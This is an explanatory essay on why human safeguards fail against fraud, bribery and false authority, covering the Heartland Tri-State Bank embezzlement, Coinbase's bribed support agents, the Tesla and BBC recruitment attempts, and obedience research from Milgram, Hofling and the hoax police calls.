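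The fraud was pig butchering, in which criminals build a relationship with the victim, show fake investment gains and persuade the victim to deposit larger and larger sums. *Victim or Perpetrator?* (Engen, 2025) reports from court filings that someone befriended Hanes on WhatsApp and slowly talked him into buying cryptocurrency. Hanes made small purchases through another bank as early as January 2023. The criminals gave him an app that showed promising gains, then told him to invest more to "unfreeze" them. From then on, the scheme worked like an advance-fee letter, with each deposit serving as a fee to release a fortune.

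Hanes used up his own accounts and $60,000 from his daughter's college fund. He also took $40,000 from his church and $10,000 from his investment club before he began taking money from the bank.

Between 30 May and 7 July 2023, he initiated ten wire transfers totaling $47.1 million to a cryptocurrency wallet in his own name, then passed the money on to accounts that the fraudsters apparently controlled. The wires ranged from $1.4 million to $10.3 million. In April 2022, Heartland had sent 16 wires, only one of them over $1 million. The Justice Department's statement, reprinted in Federal Reserve OIG's *Former CEO of Failed Bank Sentenced to Prison* (2024), lists 11 wires but gives the same total.

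Heartland did not have that much to spare, so it borrowed nearly all of the money. It drew about $24 million from credit lines at a correspondent bank, a larger bank that handles payments for smaller ones. It borrowed another $21 million from a federal home loan bank, one of the regional banks that lend to their member banks. Heartland had borrowed nothing from the home loan bank in the previous three years. By late July, only about $700,000 of the credit lines was left.

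On 5 July, Hanes asked Brian Mitchell, a neighbour and one of the bank's biggest farm clients, to lend him $12 million. He showed Mitchell an account on his phone that seemed to hold $40 million waiting for release, and insisted that the bank was not involved. Mitchell refused. The next week Mitchell heard that Hanes had wired $12.4 million of the bank's money over three days, and alerted a director.

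Hanes now admitted to the board that he had put the bank's money into cryptocurrency. He asked the directors to borrow another $18 million, saying it would make a $20 million profit and was the only chance of saving the bank. If failure meant losing the $18 million, the bet would make money on average only if its chance of success was above 18/38, or about 47%. The directors unanimously rejected the request. When one of them said he wasn't comfortable betting the farm on this, Hanes replied, "I've already bet your farm for you."

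Their refusal matters because the directors had some of the same incentives as Hanes. They were all shareholders, and the missing money had already wiped out the bank's $13.7 million of capital. If the next $18 million had vanished too, most of the loss would have fallen on the deposit insurance fund. They could have risked someone else's money to try to save the bank, but they declined. They may not yet have known how bad the position was, and they could have faced penalties of their own. Unlike Hanes, they had also not spent months talking to a friendly stranger or watched their fortune grow on an app.

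The chief financial officer alerted the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City on Friday 21 July. A week later, the state's bank commissioner closed Heartland, and another Kansas bank took over its business. Depositors lost nothing, but the failure cost the insurance fund about $54 million. The shareholders lost everything at first, but a judge later awarded them $8.1 million that the FBI had seized. Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement by a bank officer, and in August 2024 he was sentenced to 293 months in prison. Banking Dive reports that this was the maximum under the sentencing guidelines.

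### Why the controls failed

Examiners judged Heartland's controls adequate at every examination from 2017 to 2022. They praised the bank's separation of duties and its dual control, which requires two people to act before a transaction goes through.

The Federal Reserve OIG found that staff followed dual control throughout the fraud, with more than one employee taking part in sending each wire. The rule is a good defence against a clerk who steals alone, because he has to find a willing partner. It is much weaker when the request comes from the chief executive, because he can give orders to everyone who might approve it. At Heartland, all the employees who approved the wires were Hanes's subordinates and couldn't easily refuse him, so a second approval added little protection. Their approvals could all fail for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure.

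The chief financial officer's conflict of interest made things worse. American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the authorities when they suspect that a transaction involves a crime, and Heartland's policy required one for any abuse by an insider, whatever the amount. The chief financial officer was responsible for these reports but had also approved wires for Hanes. Engen says that there were eight and that the officer also sat on the board. To report Hanes, the officer would have had to report transfers they had personally approved. They filed the first report on 24 July, after all the money had gone and three days after alerting the Federal Reserve.

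So approving wires, reporting suspicious ones and informing the board depended partly on one employee who worked for Hanes, even though they look like three separate safeguards in an organisation chart.

Staff broke the rule on the size of transfers. Until 24 June, each sender could wire up to $5 million a day. Three of the first seven wires exceeded that limit, by between $1.7 million and $5.3 million. On 24 June, the board approved a stricter policy that cut the limit to $3 million and required an officer's approval for every wire. Staff were already ignoring the looser limit, so the stricter one accomplished nothing, and all three remaining wires exceeded it.

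The Federal Reserve OIG believes that staff would not have processed the wires that led to the failure if they had followed the bank's policies. The figures mostly support this. The six wires that broke a limit must have come to at least $38 million, which leaves less than $9 million for the four that complied. Heartland had $13.7 million of capital and might have survived a loss of that size. But Hanes could also have obeyed the daily limit by sending $5 million a day for ten days, and the delay would have helped only if someone was looking for theft.

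The review gives two explanations for the staff's behaviour. Interviewees at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City said employees may have hesitated to question a man who dominated the bank and was prominent in the town. One added that when this sort of abuse happens at a bank with a dominant executive, most of the employees involved say they were following his orders. The other explanation is a lack of awareness of cryptocurrency scams.

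Deference explains more than lack of awareness does. Employees could see that $10.3 million was more than $5 million without knowing anything about cryptocurrency. The wire requests also named a cryptocurrency platform, a strange destination for money from a bank that lent mainly to farmers. Staff might not have recognised pig butchering, but they had enough information to see that something was wrong. Nobody has published the approvers' accounts of what happened, so it's unclear whether they believed Hanes, feared him or assumed that he knew what he was doing.

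Hanes tried to persuade Mitchell with an app that showed $40 million, but Mitchell turned him down. Unlike the staff who approved the wires, Mitchell had his own money at stake and did not work for Hanes. One refusal can't show which of these differences mattered more, or whether Mitchell was just more sceptical than the staff.

### Tiered approval

The review proposes tiered approval, in which the approval a transfer needs depends on its size and who requests it. A junior employee's small transfer might need one colleague's approval, while an officer's large transfer would need the board's. Another regulator told the Federal Reserve OIG's staff that every exception to the wire policy should also have gone to the board. Heartland did not have tiered approval, and the OIG found no specific guidance on it in the two federal banking manuals it consulted.

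The main advantage of a tiered system is that large requests go to people who don't work for the person making them. It can also take little work to run. If Heartland had required board approval for every wire above $1 million, the directors would have had to review only one of the 16 wires sent in April 2022, but all ten of Hanes's. That month may not be typical, though, and a farm bank probably sends larger wires in some seasons.

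But a director can believe a lie too. Jim Tucker, one of Heartland's directors, told Engen that he heard about an unusually large wire in early July. He was given a plausible story about Hanes helping a young borrower, and he did not suspect a crime. When the board learned of another large wire, Hanes called it a mistake. That made Tucker suspicious, because Hanes was meticulous. The fraudsters had deceived Hanes, and he was now using pretexts to deceive his colleagues.

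The outside directors were farmers and local business owners, and the late chairman greatly admired Hanes. If Hanes had brought them the first wire in May with a good story, they might well have approved it. They would have had more trouble approving ten in six weeks, because Hanes would have needed a new explanation for each, as well as one for the borrowing.

Tiered approval could fail for the same reason the wire limits did. Staff got round the $5 million limit even though it was built into the bank's wire system, and employees who will break a limit for the chief executive may also fail to tell the board about a large wire. The rule would be harder to evade if someone outside the chief executive's control enforced it. For example, Heartland's correspondent bank, which processed its wires, could have refused any large wire that a director had not confirmed.

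Brendan Clegg, a lawyer Engen interviewed, would also require board approval for unusually high borrowing and for activities such as cryptocurrency trading. Heartland's case supports him, because Hanes could not have sent $47.1 million without the roughly $45 million the bank borrowed. A rule on borrowing might have stopped Hanes even if every control on wires had failed.

### Intelligence and knowledge

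A banker can fall for such a scam without being ignorant or unintelligent. Hanes's lawyer told the sentencing hearing that his client apparently "wasn't intelligent enough", but the lawyer's own memorandum gives plenty of evidence to the contrary. Hanes had a near-perfect grade average in agribusiness, with a minor in economics, and three years of training at a graduate school of banking. He had testified before both houses of Congress, chaired the Kansas Bankers Association and served on an advisory committee of the federal consumer finance regulator. According to Stang, most of the shareholders who wrote to the court called him one of the smartest people they had ever met, even though most of them also wanted a long sentence.

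Engen recalls that in a 2022 interview, Hanes named awareness of cryptocurrency as a top priority for his board. He joked that the town had got indoor plumbing only a few years ago and now people were worrying about the bank's response to digital currencies. Within about a year, he was buying cryptocurrency on a stranger's advice.

This doesn't prove that Hanes knew how pig butchering worked. A board can discuss digital currencies without discussing fake investment apps, and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit didn't issue its alert about the scam until September 2023, after Heartland had closed. General knowledge of digital currencies may even have hurt him by making him overconfident, as the Office of Fair Trading psychologists suspected happened to expert victims.

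Less is known about Sakaguchi. Owaahh says he had managed Noroeste's overseas funds for 14 years. That is long enough to learn that governments do not usually collect taxes through repeated private requests to a foreign bank.

The two cases show that intelligence and professional knowledge are not enough to protect someone from fraud. They can't show that intelligence offers no protection, because clever bankers who delete such messages don't make the news. Hanes was so good at his job that his colleagues checked him less, so his reputation probably made his bank less safe. Tucker asked Engen how anyone can run a bank without trusting its president.

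### What the two men knew and wanted

The fraudsters deceived Hanes into believing that the cryptocurrency gains were real, but he decided to use the bank's money knowing whose it was. Stang accepted this, arguing that the scam explained the theft but did not excuse it. For Hanes, the promised gains worked like a bribe that nobody intended to pay, because they gave him a reason to do something he knew was wrong.

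Hanes's motive is still unclear. An agent from the inspector general's office said he stole "to cover his personal losses". Banking Dive quoted a statement attributing the theft to greed. Hanes apologised and said criminals had duped him, but he never testified, and the judge noted that he had not really explained why he risked the bank. Federal Reserve staff who interviewed him in the week of the failure found his explanations unreliable and hard to follow. People in Elkhart knew him as a man who lived modestly and did not seem to need money.

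Neither explanation works well alone. Hanes's own losses before he turned to the bank were probably around $195,000, and even his smallest wire was $1.4 million, about seven times as much. He did not need that much to get his savings back, but if he had only wanted to get rich, he might have left his daughter's college fund alone. Perhaps he believed that the gains on his screen already belonged to him and that he was paying to collect them, in which case recovering his losses and making a fortune would have looked like the same thing. Once he had wired the first of the bank's money, he also needed to replace it before anyone noticed.

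Sakaguchi's position is harder to judge because it is unclear who was meant to receive the 40%. UNODC says the fraudster agreed to pay it to "Nelson Sakaguchi of Banco Noroeste", while the contract was with the bank and the offshore company. Pambazuka News' *Nigerian bank fraudsters guilty* (2005) says the gang had promised him kickbacks. He may have seen himself as a bold executive working on a profitable deal if the money was for the bank, but if it was for him, he was using his employer's money to try to make himself rich.

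The authorities treated him as both victim and suspect. The UN record describes him as the main victim, and he travelled to Lagos to testify for the prosecution. Nemr reports that by 2003 he was in a Swiss prison, facing charges over the missing money. According to Face2Face Africa, he at first claimed to have lost $9 million to $12 million in bad trades and admitted only later that he had used the bank's money for the airport, which, if true, means he knew he had something to hide.

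Owaahh reports that Sakaguchi wired $250,000 of his own money to Nigeria after Noroeste suspended him in February 1998. An accomplice who knew there was no airport would have had little reason to do that, so the payment, if it happened, suggests he still believed in the deal. He could still be guilty of embezzlement, since he may have stolen the bank's money to get a reward he believed was real.

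## Employees offered money to let criminals in

Sakaguchi and Hanes pursued fortunes that did not exist, but criminals who want to get into a company's computer systems sometimes openly offer an employee real money for access. Such an offer needs no pretext, so its success depends on whether the employee is willing to refuse.

### Coinbase's support agents

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support agents to copy customer records. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the records included addresses, account balances and images of identity documents, but nothing that would let the criminals move funds themselves. The criminals wanted a list of customers to contact while posing as Coinbase staff. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered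 the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions.

The theft affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase first estimated that it would cost $180 million to $400 million. According to the company's annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), Coinbase paid $311.2 million in reimbursements and legal costs in 2025. That is about $4,500 per affected customer.

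At least some of the agents worked in Indore, India, for TaskUs, an American outsourcing company. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) cites an unnamed source who put TaskUs workers' pay in India at $500 to $700 a month. White's newsletter cites reports of pay below $5,000 a year.

Customers suing TaskUs claim that the criminals paid $200 for each picture of an account. According to *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), they allege that one agent sometimes took as many as 200 pictures a day. If both figures are right, she earned about a third of a month's wages per picture and $40,000 on her busiest days, or roughly five to seven years' wages. The customers also allege that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that team leaders took part. TaskUs says the allegations have no merit and that it found only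 two employees who stole data.

Nobody has published the agents' accounts, so it is unclear what they thought would happen to the customers or how likely they thought they were to get caught. According to the lawsuit, the first thefts happened in September 2024, about four months before TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore. If that is right, the first agents had months to notice that nobody was stopping them.

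Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports that Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former agent in December 2025. Eslinger's *$16M Coinbase Crypto Thief 'Lolimfeelingevil' Gets 12 Yrs* (2026) reports that a Brooklyn man who impersonated Coinbase staff and drained about 100 accounts received a 12-year sentence in September 2026, though it is unclear whether he used data from the bribed agents. Coinbase confirmed another insider breach in early 2026, in which a contractor improperly viewed about 30 customers' records. TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* suggests that someone may have bribed the contractor too, but gives no evidence.

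### A Tesla employee and a BBC reporter

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020) describes a Russian man's attempt to recruit a Tesla employee in Nevada. Kriuchkov, who had been in contact with the employee in 2016, flew to the United States in July 2020. He took the employee and two companions to Lake Tahoe and paid for the group's activities. On 3 August, after a long evening of drinking, he revealed that he had come to recruit the employee.

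Kriuchkov worked for a group that paid employees to put malicious software on their employers' networks. At Tesla, the software would start a noisy attack to distract the security staff while it copied the company's data. The group would then threaten to publish the data unless Tesla paid. Kriuchkov offered a Tesla employee $500,000 and told him to keep it secret.

The employee reported Kriuchkov to Tesla's security office, Tesla told the FBI, and agents recorded the next meetings. The offer the employee reported was $500,000. Associated Press' *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021) gives the offer as $1 million, a figure the employee himself named at a recorded meeting. Nobody can tell how he would have responded to an initial offer of $1 million. The complaint does not give the employee's salary, but $500,000 is five years' pay for someone earning $100,000 a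 year.

Kriuchkov pleaded guilty. According to Butler Eagle (2021), a judge sentenced him to ten months, roughly what he had already served, and ordered him to pay about $14,825 in restitution. He had told the employee that the group expected to get $4 million from Tesla.

Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, received his offer in July 2025 from a stranger on Signal, an encrypted chat app. Tidy writes in *'You'll never need to work again'* that the stranger used the name Syndicate and claimed to represent a criminal group called Medusa. Syndicate wanted Tidy's login details so that the group could break into the BBC's systems and demand a ransom. Syndicate expected to demand tens of millions and promised Tidy a share. A quarter share of even $20 million would be $5 million, or 50 years' pay at $100,000 a year.

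Tidy consulted a senior editor and then played along to find out how such deals work. His refusal is weak evidence of how an ordinary employee would respond, because he was reporting a story and did not have the high-level access the criminals thought he had.

After three days, Tidy stalled and Syndicate lost patience. Tidy's phone began receiving requests to approve a login to his BBC account, about one a minute. The criminals were now trying to wear him down instead of tempting him with money. If he had approved a request by mistake, he would have let them in without being paid. He called the BBC's security team, which cut off all his access. Syndicate apologised that evening and said the deal was still available.

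### How recruiters try to make a bribe acceptable

In the last section's model, a payment of his bank's money looked attractive to Sakaguchi whenever *qR* > *k*. For an employee considering a bribe, *R* is the bribe, *q* is the chance that the criminals will pay it, and *k* is what he expects to lose by getting caught. Most people would also feel bad about betraying their employer even if nobody ever found out. Let *m* be the smallest sum for which he would do it if he were certain of escaping punishment. The bribe then tempts him when

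*qR* > *k* + *m*

Kriuchkov and Syndicate tried to influence every term.

| Term | Tesla employee | BBC reporter |
|---|---|---|
| *R*, the bribe | Rose from $500,000 to $1 million | Rose from 15% to 25% of the ransom |
| *q*, the chance of payment | Offers of an escrow account, a filmed promise and a small advance | Offer of a deposit of 0.5 bitcoin, about $55,000 |
| *k*, the expected loss | Claims that nobody could trace the software to him and that an earlier recruit still had his job | Promise to delete the chat |
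| *m*, the price of his conscience | Offer to blame a colleague he might want to "teach a lesson" | Suggestions that the BBC paid him badly and that many other employees had agreed |

Fear of getting caught may not be enough to make someone refuse. Suppose the Tesla employee thought he had a 5% chance of being caught by Tesla, and that this would cost him $1 million in future earnings. His expected loss, *k*, would be $50,000. If he had no scruples (*m* = 0), a $500,000 bribe would be worth taking as long as he saw more than a 10% chance of receiving it. To refuse, he would have to think detection much more likely, dread prison far more than the lost income, or have a large *m*. In the affidavit, the FBI agent attributed the employee's cooperation with the FBI to patriotism and a sense of obligation to Tesla. That suggests a large *m*, and some people may refuse any amount.

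The Coinbase agents had less to lose. At the alleged rate, an agent would have earned about ten years' wages in two of the busiest days, so the threat of dismissal was a weak deterrent. Each further picture also added less risk than the first, as with Sakaguchi's transfers.

The harm may also have been easier to ignore. An alleged hacker told Weiss and Roberts that his team bribed the agents and passed the data to other people, who tricked the customers. An agent who photographed a screen therefore did not have to deceive anyone herself, and may never have known which customers lost money.

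### Real bribes and false promises

The reward in an advance-fee scam is false, and the victim may not realise that she is doing anything wrong. A friend who can show her that *q* is zero has given her a complete reason to stop. Taking a bribe is plainly wrong, but the reward may be real. Since an employee who takes one may have judged *q* correctly, his employer has to rely on *k* and *m*.

But a briber has reasons to cheat too. Kriuchkov's group wanted the Tesla employee to install the software before it paid him, and he could hardly have complained to the police if it then refused to pay. At the first recorded meeting, the employee asked for $50,000 in advance, and Kriuchkov asked what would stop him from taking the money and doing nothing. The group first said it never paid in advance, then agreed to about $10,000, and then postponed even that. If the employee had been willing, he might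 have installed the software and never been paid.

If the lawsuit is right about how the criminals paid the Coinbase agents, an agent could test the offer by selling one picture and seeing whether the $200 arrived. Each payment was evidence that the next would come. Victims of advance-fee scams get no such reassurance, because each new fee is evidence that the reward is false.

Unlike the writer of an advance-fee letter, a briber who intends to pay also can't raise *R* for free. When Kriuchkov's group agreed to pay the employee $1 million, it cut Kriuchkov's share from $500,000 to $250,000. Syndicate's offer of a percentage was cheaper because Tidy would have received most of his money only if the BBC paid a ransom.

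### Who accepts

Sergio Garcia, who runs a company that investigates cryptocurrency crime, told Weiss and Roberts that low wages often make support agents more susceptible to bribes. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler similarly argued in 1974 that people in positions of trust should earn more than they could elsewhere, so that they would lose income if they were dismissed.

Pay can't fully explain the thefts, though. TaskUs says only two agents stole data and, if so, most of their colleagues on similar wages did not. The lawsuit alleges that the scheme spread through the office, in which case the example set by colleagues and team leaders may have mattered as much as the money.

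The criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for a 1953 book. He concluded that they had a financial problem they felt unable to share, an opportunity to solve it secretly, and a way of justifying the theft to themselves. This would explain why Syndicate told Tidy that the BBC underpaid him, since an employee who feels cheated already has a justification. But Cressey interviewed only people who had been caught stealing. Many honest employees also have money troubles and opportunities to steal, so his three conditions can't predict who will accept a bribe.

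Experiments avoid that problem because researchers also see the people who refuse. In 2002, Klaus Abbink, Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner published a laboratory experiment in which some participants could bribe others for a favourable decision. Bribery was about as common when the decision cost other participants money as when it did not. It was significantly rarer when corrupt pairs faced a small chance of losing all their earnings, even though participants tended to underestimate that chance. If real employees respond similarly, a visible risk of detection will deter more of them than reminders about victims. But laboratory experiments involve small sums, and participants are not betraying a real employer.

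### The offers nobody hears about

The three cases can't show what share of employees accept bribes, because most people who refuse an offer have no reason to tell the public, and those who accept try to hide it. Kriuchkov claimed that one recruit was still working for the company he had betrayed three and a half years earlier. Kriuchkov had an obvious reason to invent this recruit, but if the claim was true, the recruit is missing from any count of known cases.

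The known cases could overstate or understate how often employees accept these offers, as two invented examples show. Suppose criminals approach 1,000 employees and 100 accept. Employers catch 50 of those 100, and nine of the 900 who refuse go public. The public hears of 59 offers, so the acceptance rate appears to be 85% when it is really 10%. Now suppose that 500 accept but employers catch only 25 of them, while 100 of the 500 who refuse go public. The rate then appears to be 20% when it is really 50%.

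TaskUs's figures also don't include how many people the criminals approached. Two thieves among more than 200 agents would mean an acceptance rate below 1% if the criminals approached everyone, but 50% if they approached only four people.

A low acceptance rate would not make a large workforce safe, since the criminals may need only one person to agree. But the recruiter has to reveal his plan to everyone he approaches, and anyone who refuses can report him. Suppose he approaches people one at a time, 1% accept, and one in ten of those who refuse report him. The chance that he finds a willing employee before anyone reports him is

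0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

If only one in 100 of those who refuse reports him, the chance rises to about 50%. A recruiter who already works in the office can do even better, because he knows which colleagues are likely to agree and which might report him. Kriuchkov was an outsider, and the only Tesla employee he is known to have approached reported him.

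## Orders from a supposed authority: volunteers, nurses and restaurant managers

Unlike a briber, a person in authority may not have to offer a gatekeeper anything, because following instructions is a normal part of most jobs. The employees who approved Hanes's wires at Heartland apparently got nothing for it. Psychologists have studied obedience to authority since 1961, when Stanley Milgram of Yale University began testing whether ordinary people would hurt a stranger because a scientist told them to.

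### Milgram's procedure

The first results appeared in Milgram (1963), *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. Milgram recruited 40 men from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers, for what they thought was a study of memory. He paid each man $4.50 and told him he could keep it whatever happened, so nobody had a financial reason to continue.

Each volunteer met a mild-mannered man who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the other man the "learner". The teacher saw the learner strapped into a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist, then sat down at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer in a word test, the teacher had to give him a shock, one step higher each time.

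The learner received no shocks, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher objected, the experimenter gave up to four replies, starting with a polite request and ending with the claim that the teacher had no choice. If the teacher still refused, the experiment stopped.

All 40 men went to at least 300 volts. Five stopped there, nine stopped over the next five steps, and 26 (65%) went on to 450 volts. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected 1.2% to reach 450 volts.

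Most of the men believed the shocks were extremely painful, and many sweated, trembled or stuttered as they gave them. They don't seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. In a later version described in Milgram (1965), *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, participants who could choose the voltage went up to 82.5 volts on average, compared with 368 volts for those under orders.

Raising the voltage in small steps probably helped keep volunteers going, as small steps help keep victims paying in advance-fee scams. A man who has just given a 285-volt shock has no obvious reason to treat 300 volts as different.

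### Distance and refusing colleagues

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter. Overall, 43.6% of the 740 participants went to 450 volts, but the rate varied greatly between versions.

| Version | Participants who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
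| Learner pounds on the wall but does not speak | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner protests aloud | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded orders and a phone number | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves only a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

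Obedience was much lower when the experimenter left the room. Milgram later reported that some participants gave weaker shocks than required while assuring the experimenter by telephone that they were following the procedure. They found lying to him easier than openly refusing, which suggests that part of his power came from the awkwardness of refusing someone face to face.

In the version closest to office work, the participant read out the word pairs while an actor gave the shocks, and only three of the 40 participants quit. Many gatekeepers are in this position, since they approve or prepare an action that a colleague carries out.

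In one version of Milgram's experiment, two actors sat beside the participant as fellow teachers and refused to continue, one after the 150-volt shock and the other after the 210-volt shock. Four of the 40 participants continued to the highest shock, compared with 26 of 40 in the comparison group. Milgram found no other variation as effective at undermining the experimenter's authority.

His table of stopping points suggests that the second refusal mattered more than the first. Between the two refusals, 12 of the 39 remaining participants stopped, compared with seven of 39 over the same voltages in the comparison group. Immediately after the second, 12 of the remaining 27 stopped, while nobody in the comparison group stopped at that point. The first refusal may have prepared people for the second, so the table can't show what effect the second would have had alone.

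Most participants did not realise how much their colleagues had influenced them. Of the 36 who defied the experimenter, 27 said they would have stopped anyway. But only 14 of the 40 people in the comparison group stopped, so about half of those 27 were probably wrong.

These comparisons are limited because most versions had only 40 participants, and some had 20. Milgram ran one version twice with different actors, and obedience was 65% the first time and 50% the second, so a difference of 15 points between two versions may mean very little. The differences were much larger when colleagues refused or the experimenter was absent. Haslam and colleagues analysed all the versions together and also found that both factors affected obedience, though only one version had colleagues who refused.

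### Would people still obey?

Ethics committees would not allow a researcher to repeat Milgram's experiment in full, so the partial replication that the psychologist Jerry Burger published in 2009 stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demanded to be let out. At that point, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to go on, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) in Milgram's version. With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

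Burger did not observe how many people would have obeyed fully. In Milgram's version, 26 of the 33 people who passed 150 volts continued to 450 volts. If the same proportion held for Burger's participants, about 55% would have done so.

Burger also had 30 people watch another teacher refuse early in the session, and 63% of them were still willing to continue. Refusing colleagues had a larger effect in Milgram's experiment, but he used two of them, and the first one's refusal also had a fairly small effect. A single dissenting colleague may not be enough to stop someone from following a harmful order.

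More recent studies have tested which kinds of authority people obey. FORRT, an organisation that tracks replications, describes a 2025 study by Grzyb and colleagues in its record *Replicating Milgram*. Obedience was close to Milgram's levels, and neither the location nor the way the researchers framed the study made a significant difference. Petrova (2026), *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, describes another replication, in which people followed harmful orders from women as readily as from men.

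### The doctor on the telephone

Milgram's volunteers were new to the laboratory and had no professional duty to the learner. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published a study of working nurses, whose job included protecting their patients.

A man telephoned 22 nurses on hospital wards. He gave the name of a doctor they did not know and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of "Astroten", saying he would sign the order when he arrived. Researchers had put a bottle of it in each ward's medicine cabinet. The drug was fictitious and the capsules were harmless, but the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams.

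A nurse who obeyed would break several rules. Hospital policy did not allow telephone orders for medicine, the drug was not on the approved list, and the dose was twice the maximum. She also had no evidence that the caller was a doctor. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses prepared the dose and set off to give it before an observer stopped them.

The researchers had asked 12 other nurses and 21 nursing students what they would do in this situation. Ten of the nurses and all the students said they would not give the drug. So 94% of those asked predicted they would refuse, but 95% of those who got the call complied. Milgram found the same gap. All 40 adults he asked to imagine his experiment expected to defy the experimenter. A gatekeeper's prediction of how she would react to a bad order is therefore almost no evidence of what she would do.

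Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that about half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The others had not noticed, so the label failed as a safeguard and they never had to decide whether to give a dose they knew was too high.

Milgram's experimenter had less influence over volunteers when he gave orders by telephone, but Hofling's doctor could still influence nurses that way. Nurses were used to taking orders from doctors, sometimes by telephone despite the rules, whereas Milgram's volunteers had never done anything like his experiment. The doctor was also expected on the ward soon, so a nurse who ignored him would probably have to explain herself in person.

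### A known drug and someone to ask

In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson reported a similar experiment with very different results. A caller ordered an overdose of Valium, a common sedative, and the nurses could consult colleagues as they normally would. Only two of 18 were ready to give it.

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Given the sample sizes, the true compliance rate was probably between 77% and nearly 100% for nurses in Hofling's situation and between 1% and 35% for those in Rank and Jacobson's. It is hard to tell which change between the studies was responsible.

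| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Fictitious | Familiar |
| Caller | Unknown doctor | Name of a doctor the nurses knew |
| Colleagues | No chance to consult them | Free to consult them |
| Ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

The doctor's name probably doesn't explain the fall in compliance, because nurses should be more willing to obey a doctor they know. That leaves the familiar drug and the chance to consult colleagues. A nurse who knows Valium can recognize a dangerous dose without a label and picture what it would do to the patient. Asking a colleague gives her a second judgement from someone the caller has not spoken to, and perhaps an ally if she has to refuse. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, also says that consulting others reduced compliance and that the nurses who refused felt responsible for what happened.

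At least ten nurses in Hofling's study said they had noticed the overdose but went ahead anyway. Some may have said this because they were embarrassed to admit they had missed it, but if most were telling the truth, noticing was not enough to stop them. They also needed the confidence to act on what they had noticed, which could have come from knowing the drug or from a colleague's support.

Separating the two causes would require four groups of nurses, one for each combination of a familiar or unfamiliar drug and having or not having colleagues to ask. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. The studies also took place 11 years apart in different hospitals, and nurses may have become more willing to question doctors by the time of the second. The comparison shows that nearly all trained professionals can comply with a dangerous order under some conditions and almost none under others,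 but it doesn't show how much each safeguard reduces compliance.

### The hoax police calls

For about a decade up to 2004, a man posing as a police officer called fast-food restaurants across the United States and told managers to detain and search an employee. According to press reports, there were about 70 such calls in some 30 states. The best-known was in April 2004, to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. The Kentucky Court of Appeals set out the facts in its 2009 decision in *McDonald's Corp. v. Ogborn*.

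The caller told an assistant manager that an 18-year-old employee was suspected of theft, and claimed to have the restaurant's manager on another line. The assistant manager held the employee in an office and searched her on the caller's instructions. When the assistant manager had to go back to work, she brought in her fiancé to watch the employee. He followed the caller's orders and abused the employee, for which he later went to prison. The employee's ordeal lasted more than three hours.

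A cook at the restaurant refused to do what the caller asked, but the detention continued. Later, a maintenance worker also refused and told the assistant manager that something was wrong. She telephoned her manager, who had not been speaking to the police, and the hoax ended.

The cook and the maintenance worker refused orders from the same caller the fiancé obeyed, which shows that the call did not overpower everyone. They were also new to the call, whereas the assistant manager had spent hours taking one small step after another by the time the maintenance worker arrived.

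The false claim about the manager removed the assistant manager's most obvious check, because she thought her superior had already approved what was happening. As with the false lawyers in the New York fraud, the attacker supplied the second opinion. One genuine call to the manager at the start would probably have ended the deception.

A jury awarded the employee $6.1 million in 2007. The main issue was whether McDonald's had known about earlier hoaxes and failed to warn its restaurants properly. The jury also awarded $1.1 million to the assistant manager as a victim of the hoax, although she had received probation for her part in the detention. The appeal court reduced her award but upheld most of the verdict. Another jury acquitted the man accused of making the call.

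Nobody knows how many managers hung up, so the 70 known calls can't show what share of managers would comply.

### Why people obeyed

According to McGill University, Milgram first suspected that obedient participants had chosen to cooperate with the experimenter, but later argued that they had given up their agency. In what he called the "agentic state", a person sees himself as an instrument of someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for the result.

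The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has revived a version of this idea. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, a review of her work, describes brain scans that differ depending on whether people give shocks under orders or choose freely. But the theory does not explain why some people in the same situation refuse. It also fits poorly with how Milgram's participants behaved. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* notes that many were visibly distressed and tried to help the learner by stressing the right answers. People who felt no responsibility would have had little reason to help.

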